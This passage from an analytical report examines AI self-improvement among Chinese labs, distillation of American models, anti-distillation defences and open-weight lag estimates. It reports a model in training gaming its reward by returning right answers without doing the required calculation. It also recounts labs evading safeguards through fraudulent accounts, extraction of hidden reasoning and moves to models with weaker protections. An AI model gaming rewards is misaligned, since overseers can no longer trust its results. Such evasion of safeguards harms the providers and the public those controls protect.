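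On MLE-Bench Lite, the original Qwen model won medals in 39% of attempts and the trained one in 61%. Both ran in the same harness, for 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics chip, so the training accounts for the difference. A more elaborate version of the harness raised the trained model's rate to 71%, just below the 73% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters. The team kept competitions that overlap with the benchmark out of the training data. It also tested both models on NatureBench Lite, which isn't made of competitions. The original model matched the best known result on 50% of those tasks, and the trained one did so on 70%.

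That is encouraging for followers, since a small model trained for one kind of research can come close to much larger general ones, and Frontis is releasing the weights and tools. But the agent builds small prediction models, and nothing here shows that it could help train a large language model.

In the second project, an OpenAI model did the research instead of the follower's own. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the National University of Singapore and two companies used GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, to lead the development of iCoder-27B, which writes circuit designs and programs for graphics chips. 机器之心's *AI到底能不能自己造AI？* (2026) reports that the agent prepared the data, chose experiments, diagnosed failures and revised the training method. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, partly on correct solutions by DeepSeek V4 Pro.

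Some of the agent's most useful work was fixing failures in training. In one training stage, the model began to repeat its reasoning and stopped producing finished code. The agent found that the training method used the preferences of a better-informed version of the model as a measure of what worked, and it redesigned the method to adjust the parameters in the direction indicated by test results. Later, the model learned to write programs that returned the right answer without doing the required calculation, so the agent withheld any reward unless the program did the calculation.

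Human experts supplied the goal, resource limits, reliable tests and detailed written procedures. They also proposed the training stage that failed at first. The number of correct solutions on one benchmark of graphics chip programs then rose from 28 to 74. The follower needed OpenAI's model to get this better model.

### The five-level roadmap

Chinese developers have begun to treat this work as its own field, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successors. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, named "self-evolution" as the most important AI trend of the next twelve months. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), has described RSI as a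 critical path to artificial general intelligence and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. These statements show that the developers have ambitions for RSI, but they are not evidence that it has produced results.

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua, ByteDance, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans* (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). The roadmap divides self-improvement into five levels of autonomy. Its subtitle, *Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, implies that this goal has not yet been reached.

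*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics study, describes what appears to be the same scale, from carrying out improvements at the bottom to improving the process of improvement at the top. The study places its own system on the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth. The system improves a robot's stored skills without changing the underlying model, much as M2.7 improved a harness. A project can therefore move partway up the scale without producing a better model.

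The developers of the open model *ZGCM-1* (2026) used their own five-level scale to rate AI's autonomy in the work of building it. Nine of the main contributors each rated 11 kinds of task. At level 4, AI works independently towards goals that people have set. At level 5, it also chooses the research goals and coordinates the work across stages. Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5, and the team's final levels ranged from 2 to 4.

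These are the opinions of people rating their own project, but they fit MiniMax's account. M2.7's hundred rounds would count as level 4, because people chose the goal and the agent did the rest, while the reinforcement learning team's daily routine would rank lower. Because the level varies between tasks, a single level for a whole company is also not very informative. A follower could match the leader in fixing code and be far behind it in planning experiments.

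### Whether any of these cases shows compounding

Research compounds if an improved system is better at making the next improvement. A higher score doesn't show this, because an agent can keep improving a harness without getting better at making improvements, just as an engineer can improve a program every week for a year without becoming a better engineer.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes a direct check called the swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares the results. Suppose a harness lets a model solve 40 of 100 programming tasks. If an old agent raises that to 46 in a hundred rounds, and its successor raises it from 40 to 52 in the same number of rounds, the successor is the better improver. One such result could be luck, so the test needs repeating. Chen and colleagues reserve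 the word "compounding" for a stronger pattern, in which repeated swap tests show that the gains are growing.

The table sets out the five claims that they distinguish and what the two best-documented cases offer for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | M2.7's harness rounds | Frontis-MA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Higher scores on tasks that played no part in development | 30% gain, on internal tests only | Yes, on two benchmarks |
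| Gains build up from round to round | A separate test after each round | No scores by round | One generation so far |
| The process works repeatedly | Two or more full reruns | One run | A second Qwen model also improved, from 35% to 53% |
| The later system is a better improver | A swap test | None | Partly |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated swap tests with growing gains | None | None |

Frontis-MA1 comes closest. The original model and the trained one worked on the same tasks in the same harness with the same amount of time, and the trained one built better programs. This is a kind of swap test, but the programs were competition solutions, and neither model had to produce the next Frontis-MA1. The team calls the project a single step of "meta-evolution", the level below RSI on its own scale. It notes that people still chose the tasks, the scoring and when to train, and that full self-improvement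 would take several generations.

iCoder doesn't close the loop either, because the model that improved is not the one that did the research. It may now write better programs for graphics chips, which AI developers need, but GPT-5.6 Sol would be no better at leading the next project. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that reads up on a problem, designs an experiment, runs it and analyses the result, and that found better model architectures, training data and training algorithms. Its comparisons with rival search methods show that the system is well designed. To show compounding, it would have to use those discoveries to train a new model and then do better research with it.

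Proof of this kind is rare across the field. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI, and only 22% of them evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later version from the same starting point on the same budget. This matters because a process can look successful while achieving nothing. In one robotics study they cite, change after change passed its tests, but the robot never managed the task.

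Followers may still gain from better models, despite the missing proof. A research loop requires a newer model to be better at research and its research to help produce the next model. There is some evidence for each condition separately. Newer Kimi and Claude models do better on research tasks, which supports the first, and MiniMax reports that M2.7 did part of the work on its own development, which supports the second. But nobody has measured how much an improvement in one of a follower's models made the next one stronger or sped up its arrival.

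MiniMax's later releases can't show how much one model's research contributed to the next, because too much else changed between them. M3, released eleven weeks after M2.7, had a new attention mechanism that greatly reduced the computation needed to process long texts. M4 followed six months later, with 2.74 trillion parameters and a large programme of reinforcement learning.

A swap test of whole models would settle more, but it would take a lot of computing power. MiniMax would have to give an old and a new research agent the same unfinished model, staff support and chips, and let each produce a successor. Under the rule in the worked calculation, where research speed is 1 + *m*, an agent at *m* = 2 should make one and a half times as much progress as one at *m* = 1. A company short of chips has little reason to use them for a duplicate training run. Frontis could run the test with far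 less computing power by having the original Qwen model and Frontis-MA1 each design the training of a second generation.

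## Renting the leader's models as research labour

In the iCoder project, researchers outside OpenAI had one of OpenAI's models lead the development of their own model. Any follower that can rent a leading model can try the same, or it can distil the rented model by training its own model on the rented model's answers. Most of the public argument is about distillation, but the symmetry objection depends more on research help, because it assumes that followers can use the leader's automated researchers.

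### Research help and training data

Suppose a follower's training run keeps crashing. An engineer sends the code and logs to a rented model, such as Claude or GPT, which finds the bug and writes a fix. The follower then finishes the run on its own data. The fix may have saved a week, but the finished model is the same as if a person had written it, so nobody could tell from the finished model that a rented one had helped.

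Distillation changes the model itself by training it, as the "student", to give answers like those of a "teacher" model. The student can also pick up the teacher's phrasing and habits, which outsiders can look for. Distillation also requires a great many answers, which makes the requests themselves easier to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signs as enormous numbers of repetitive requests, concentrated on a few subjects that are valuable for training. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious.

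Requests for research help have no such pattern. A hundred AI researchers make requests as varied as their work, and engineers at banks, universities and small software firms also ask why a training run has crashed. A provider can watch for subjects that only frontier developers ask about, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, but much of AI research is ordinary programming.

In terms of the worked calculation, research help speeds up the follower's research for as long as the follower can rent the model. Distillation, like copying ideas, makes the follower's own model more capable, and it speeds up research only through that model. If the follower loses access, it loses the research help at once but keeps what it has distilled.

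A rented model can also grade a student model's answers or write practice tasks for it. This falls between research labour and distillation, because the student doesn't imitate the rented model's text, but the rented model's judgement still shapes what the student learns. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic says Chinese labs did

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

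These accusations were mainly about training data. In its May policy paper, Anthropic added that Chinese labs use American models "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave details in September, describing campaigns by seven labs. The table lists what each lab did with Claude besides collecting answers, according to that report.

| Lab | Exchanges counted | Other work Claude did for it |
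|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May–July | Infrastructure for model development, practice environments for reinforcement learning, research on model architecture |
| Moonshot | 23 million, May–July | Answering customers' requests in place of Kimi |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Answering some customers' requests in place of DeepSeek's own models |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Judging outputs, filtering training data, writing tasks and tests |
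| Xiaomi | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Rebuilding programming environments, judging answers |
| SenseTime | No figure | Writing the distillation software, launching and monitoring training runs |
| MiniMax | No new figure | None described |

If Anthropic is right, at least two of these labs used Claude as research labour. SenseTime had it monitor training runs, the job OpenAI's agents do best, and Alibaba used it for architecture research as well as engineering. The exchange counts don't show how much of this work Claude did, because Anthropic counted the exchanges as distillation traffic and could have missed research help given through an account that looked like any other programmer's.

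When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower that already has a way to access the leader's models can therefore cut the rest of the release delay to as little as a day once a new model is on sale.

### Replies and independent evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on them. Google and OpenAI have made similar accusations, but they have the same commercial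 interest.

Anthropic's May paper cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that spares them from building their own data pipelines. Both sources concern training data rather than research help. For research help, the best evidence from outside the American labs is iCoder, whose developers openly described how GPT-5.6 Sol ran their experiments. However, they were a research team with a specialised model, not one of the large labs.

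Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly singled out users of certain coding harnesses, including Claude Code, which Li, Yang and colleagues used to run DeepSeek V4 Pro in June and July. If they used DeepSeek's paid service instead of the downloaded weights, Claude may have done part of the work. There is no sign of a large effect, since DeepSeek V4 Pro came last of the seven models, but it would be safer for anyone testing a follower's model to run the weights themselves.

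### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of a leader's computing power can make up for the shortage by using what they have more efficiently. It evaluates each method by whether it helps the follower much more than the leader. If a new technique doubles what everyone gets from their chips, the leader still gets ten times as much as the follower.

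One of the three routes Epoch considers is for a follower to invent better methods faster than the leader. A shortage of chips pushes labs to take risks on methods that save computing power, and DeepSeek has produced some notable ones. But testing ideas also takes chips, and some inventions, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, save more computing power in larger training runs. The leading labs also pay better. Epoch suspects that this route favours the leading labs, if anyone.

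Followers can also copy the leader's inventions. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models' weights.

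The last of the three routes is to use the leader's models, by which Epoch mostly means distillation. It is the only route that Epoch thinks clearly helps followers more. The table gives Epoch's figures for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and for four smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

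| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about one twenty-fifth of the teacher's active parameters and keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, but only 36% on the harder AIME. The apparent saving from distillation therefore depends heavily on the test. The saving in early training is more than a hundredfold when measured by MATH but only several-fold when measured by GPQA.

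Epoch has less evidence about ability across many subjects. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they learned from, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Epoch guesses from such cases that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold. It also warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that a lab still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning.

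If the leader's models become available after three months, the worked calculation puts a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power about nine months behind on the estimate from *AI 2027*'s interviews and about 17 months behind on Gan's assumption. If distillation made the follower's computing power go three times as far, these lags would fall to about six and ten months. That assumption is generous, because distillation saves computing power on training a model but not on testing new methods, and Epoch notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

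Epoch's test is stricter than the symmetry objection requires. As Epoch says, a method that helps both sides equally leaves the leader with ten times the computing power. But it can still shorten the lag in calendar time, as access to the leader's models did in the worked calculation.

### What the labour would cost

Data for distillation is cheap. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $2.5 million.

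Renting models as research labour costs much more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. A follower with 100 researchers who each used that much would pay $60 million over a year of 250 working days.

Even that is too low for a follower that wanted to use agents as OpenAI does, because a few people there use far more than the median. The heaviest tenth each used more than $23,000 a day. Ten researchers at that rate and another 40 at $2,400 a day would cost about $82 million a year, even if the other 50 used nothing.

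Sixty million dollars is a large sum for the smaller followers. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If Anthropic had spent, say, $5 billion, the two together would have spent less than $500 million. Split equally, that would make $60 million about a quarter of each company's spending. The sum would matter much less to a company the size of Alibaba.

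The same money would rent about 2,300 H100 chips for a year at $3 an hour, and a follower that could get the chips might prefer them. But if a lab has money and can't buy enough chips, renting a model gives it computing power it couldn't otherwise get, because the model runs on the provider's chips. Export controls are meant to put labs in this position.

The other alternative is to hire more researchers. Epoch puts a junior researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, against about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI bill of $600,000 per researcher would therefore pay for three to six more junior researchers at DeepSeek but fewer than two at OpenAI. This means agents have to achieve more in China than in the US to be worth their list price.

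A follower could cut the bill to $6 million by buying grey-market access at a tenth of the list price. It could also give routine work to a cheap model and rent the best one only for hard problems. In the tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, a run with GLM-5.2 cost 37% as much as one with Opus 4.7. At that ratio, giving nine-tenths of the work to the cheaper model would bring the bill to about $26 million.

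Renting can't remove the leader's advantage in cost and access. The leader pays only what its own model costs to run, while customers pay the list price, and it decides how much capacity to sell. Epoch warns that frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than their competitors can, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April, Epoch thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. Since then, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI has quadrupled in two months, and a follower would have had to quadruple its payments to a competitor to match that increase.

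### Contracts and regional bans

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, and Anthropic says they also prohibit industrial-scale illicit distillation. These terms matter to an American or European follower with a legal department and assets that a court could reach. But a lab that gets access under false names has already broken them, and the contract then only gives the provider grounds to close the accounts. It isn't clear that the law adds much, since Anthropic suggested in May that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal.

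The ban on competing models is also hard to apply to research help. Claude might repair a company's data pipeline for a customer-service product, and a year later the company might use the same pipeline for a rival to Claude.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But the seven labs in its September report, all based in China, bought access through intermediaries that hold large numbers of accounts under false identities. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

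The ban makes the leader's models less useful for research. The follower may lose its account in the middle of a project, and it can't keep its work secret. Anthropic says that resellers often record the traffic and sell the transcripts, and that SenseTime bought some of these for training. A lab that works on a new architecture through a reseller may be giving its ideas to other labs. It is also showing those ideas to Anthropic, which is presumably how Anthropic knows that Alibaba was doing architecture research.

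### Usage limits and hidden reasoning

Distillers want a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer, more than the answer itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google began to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed 44% more often but was still capable at programming.

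Labs found ways to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic has responded with several measures since the summer. New accounts can no longer alter the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, and with Fable 5.2 this applies to every account. Anthropic also uses filters to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. It lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying and, since September 24, has charged them for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

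According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Even a real cut of 90% might not be enough to prevent distillation, because a lab that used to collect 100 billion tokens would still get 10 billion, more than the 4 billion that Epoch thinks is sufficient to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion.

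Hiding a model's reasoning and limiting its use do little to stop a follower from using it for research. If Claude repairs a training script, the script runs just as well whether or not the follower can see how Claude worked out the repair. Usage limits strict enough to stop this research would also stop other customers, since any company whose programmers rely on agents uses the models heavily too.

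Limits on particular subjects are more relevant. Anthropic's restrictions on frontier AI development in Fable 5 apply to the research help itself, and they drew more anger than any of the measures against distillation. After the backlash over silent downgrades, the company apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). No one has published a test of how much AI research these restrictions prevent.

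Zhipu's experience with another set of limits in Fable suggests that such limits can work. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave up after running into safeguards that Anthropic had strengthened for that subject. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. If a follower seeking research help were also pushed back to an older model, that would amount to a longer release delay.

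### Government orders and pending laws

Of these barriers, only the June 2026 order against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely stopped research help from the models it covered, and only because Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Followers still had Claude's Opus models, and Anthropic's own counts show that Chinese labs used them heavily that summer.

An order of this kind would be easier to accept if providers could tell who their customers were. Anthropic can now require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it closes those that don't provide it. But it doesn't check everyone, and verifying a reseller's identity reveals little about who uses the models through it.

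Congress has not yet passed a law on distillation. The White House has issued a memo on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill by May. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. She also wants the government to put the labs involved on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. A more modest bipartisan bill from October would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

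*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Two other proposals it describes would stop federal agencies or the Pentagon from using Chinese models. These bans might cost followers some sales but wouldn't stop them from renting American models. A law against distillation might not cover research help unless Congress wrote it to. Entity listing could matter more if the government treated access to a model as an export, as it did in June.

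### The case against barriers

These barriers also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation around Claude's reasoning, and some have had to rewrite their software. Its filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but a firm whose agents send 10,000 requests a day could lose up to ten a day and still pay for them. Limits on AI research also affect academics and safety researchers, whose questions about training look much like a competitor's.

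Defences against distillation also cost the provider money. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. At $25 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $25 million, which could have gone towards the chips its lead depends on. Distillers move to companies that accept the traffic, as Zhipu did, and those companies get the income. This is why Anthropic wants other providers to adopt the same defences. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, has instead suggested that the company's progress with technical defences makes government action less urgent.

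Jeremy Howard objects that barriers concentrate power in the company that already has the best model. Anthropic's answer is mostly about safety. It says that distilled models lack the originals' safeguards, and that a student model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it is trained on hardly touch on those subjects. This is a serious argument against distillation but a weaker one against research help, which doesn't directly pass on any of Claude's abilities. To justify restricting research help, Anthropic has to rely on its wider case for slowing its rivals or the field as a whole.

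A leader that stops its rivals from using its models also loses information about what they are working on. Anthropic could see which abilities Zhipu was after and what Alibaba was building because both companies used Claude for the work. If they do the same work on their own models, nobody outside those companies will know about it.

Rival developers could already do a good deal of their research with their own models instead of rented ones. On the 36 tasks that Li, Yang and colleagues used, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored only 0.06 below Claude Opus 4.7, so Zhipu would lose little on work of that kind if it could no longer rent Opus. But GLM-5.2 may be that good partly because Zhipu trained its models on Claude's reasoning. If so, barriers that kept Zhipu from using Claude would set it back further with each new generation of models.

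## How long rivals wait for a capability: Claude Mythos and Kimi K3

Nobody outside a lab can rent or download a model before its developer releases it. The worked calculation assumed a release delay of three months. The actual delay for Claude Mythos Preview is known because Anthropic published the date its staff began using the model.

### Claude Mythos, from first use to general sale

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems, a precaution it had never taken before. On April 7 it gave the model to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, and withheld it from everyone else mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic names Google and Microsoft, which build their own models,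 among these partners. But the terms allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so it was still unreleased for AI research.

General sale began on June 9 with Claude Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and it cost less than half as much. The US export controls interrupted sales from June 12 to July 1.

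| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start to use Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 7 | Selected partners get it, for cybersecurity only | 42 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 goes on general sale | 105 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | 108 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | 127 |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 153 |

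The release delay was therefore 3.5 months for a commercial customer, or 4.2 months for one who needed lasting access. It was five months for a user of open weights, if Kimi K3 is as good at research as Mythos Preview.

For some research, the commercial delay did not end in June, because Fable 5's filters still catch requests for help with frontier language models. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless its developer has arranged a substitute. Anthropic expected the original version of the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). But frontier developers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, so even filters that affect little traffic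 could block much of what a rival wants to do.

### Whether Kimi K3 matched it

Moonshot AI's documentation for Kimi K3 includes scores on two tests of AI research. In PostTrainBench, an agent tries to improve small language models by training them further. MLS-Bench-Lite covers a range of machine learning problems. Moonshot compared K3 with Fable 5, not with Mythos Preview.

| Model | PostTrainBench | MLS-Bench-Lite |
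|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4 | 35.5 |

K3 scored almost as high as Fable 5 on MLS-Bench-Lite, but its PostTrainBench score was only about a third of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's. Small differences mean little, because Moonshot ran some of these tests itself and took other scores from the official PostTrainBench results, which came from faster chips. K3 was the closest open-weight model to Mythos available in July, and five months is the shortest defensible estimate of the delay. If K3 fell short of Mythos, the delay also includes the wait for a better open model.

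K3 may have been a better tool than Fable 5 for the subjects that Anthropic's filters cover. When a rival asked Fable 5 for help with a training pipeline, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on both tests. K3 also scored slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. So from July 27, the restriction meant to keep rivals from using Anthropic's best model for frontier research may have left them worse off only by the difference between Fable 5 and K3.

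### What it takes to use Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 17. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, it stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It released the weights for download only ten days after the announcement. Moonshot has not said when its researchers started using the model.

At launch, K3 was generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ranked it above Fable 5 on their own combination of benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. K3's standing has since slipped. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it scored 56.0% with tools, seven points below Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% for the company's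 newest model, which puts K3 18 points behind the leader after less than four months.

K3's licence is looser than the terms for Claude or GPT, but it does have conditions. A company that sells access to models must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if the company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most serious followers sell access to models, so this condition could apply to them. Whether internal research counts as a commercial purpose is a legal question, and Moonshot would have trouble finding out what a rival did with a downloaded copy.

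Hardware is a bigger obstacle for small groups. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Just holding them in memory takes twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips. One user ran the model on 16, spread over two machines, and published the details in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. The weights filled about 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each chip, leaving the rest for the model's work. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with the popular program vLLM, also lists two machines with H200 chips as a working set-up. However, the user hit a memory bug in vLLM and switched to another program. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the cloud company Northflank.

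At $3 per chip-hour, 16 chips would cost about $420,000 a year and 64 about $1.7 million, though H200s often cost more than that. A lab that trains its own large models already has far more chips than this, but every chip that runs K3 is one fewer for experiments. A lab can instead pay a host to run K3. On the day of the release, seven hosts offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. A follower that rents K3 also doesn't depend on a single supplier, because if one host cuts it off, it can switch to another or run the model itself.

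### Why the clock starts at internal use

Press coverage usually measures a follower's lag between public releases. By that measure, Kimi K3, an open-weights model, was 48 days behind Fable 5. But by June 9, Anthropic's researchers had been working with a Mythos model for 105 days, and the advantage that matters here comes from that work. A model can speed up its developer's research even if it never goes on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on unreleased models, describes how companies use them for AI research, at first alongside human researchers.

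Measuring the lag from release also makes rivals seem to catch up faster when a leader holds a model back. If Anthropic had not started selling Fable 5 until July 26, open weights would have seemed to follow within a day. Yet users of open weights would have waited just as long as they actually did, and commercial customers would have waited nearly seven weeks longer.

Internal use is still an imprecise starting point. Staff received an early version in February, which may have been weaker than the April model. Companies also rarely publish the date internal use began, so outsiders usually have to use other dates, such as the end of training. Long waits are not new. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

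Anthropic's gain from its head start is less certain than the length of that head start. The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. If the model had doubled Anthropic's pace, then in 105 days the company would have gained an extra 105 days of ordinary progress over a rival that worked without AI. The real gain must have been smaller, because rivals could use Opus 4.6 during that time.

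### Estimates of the open-weight lag

Kimi K3 is only one case, but several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general. Their estimates range from about four to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lowest estimate of the lag. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. In May 2026, Epoch found that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or eight points on the index. Epoch estimates longer lags on narrower subjects. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber skills, at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

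The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to beat landmark closed models on four tests of agents. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

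Another analysis measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks. It split each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reached several steps 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The current lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private.

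| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Four tests of agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | Mixed subjects | 4–6 months |
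| 17 benchmarks, private questions | Mixed subjects | 8–10 months |

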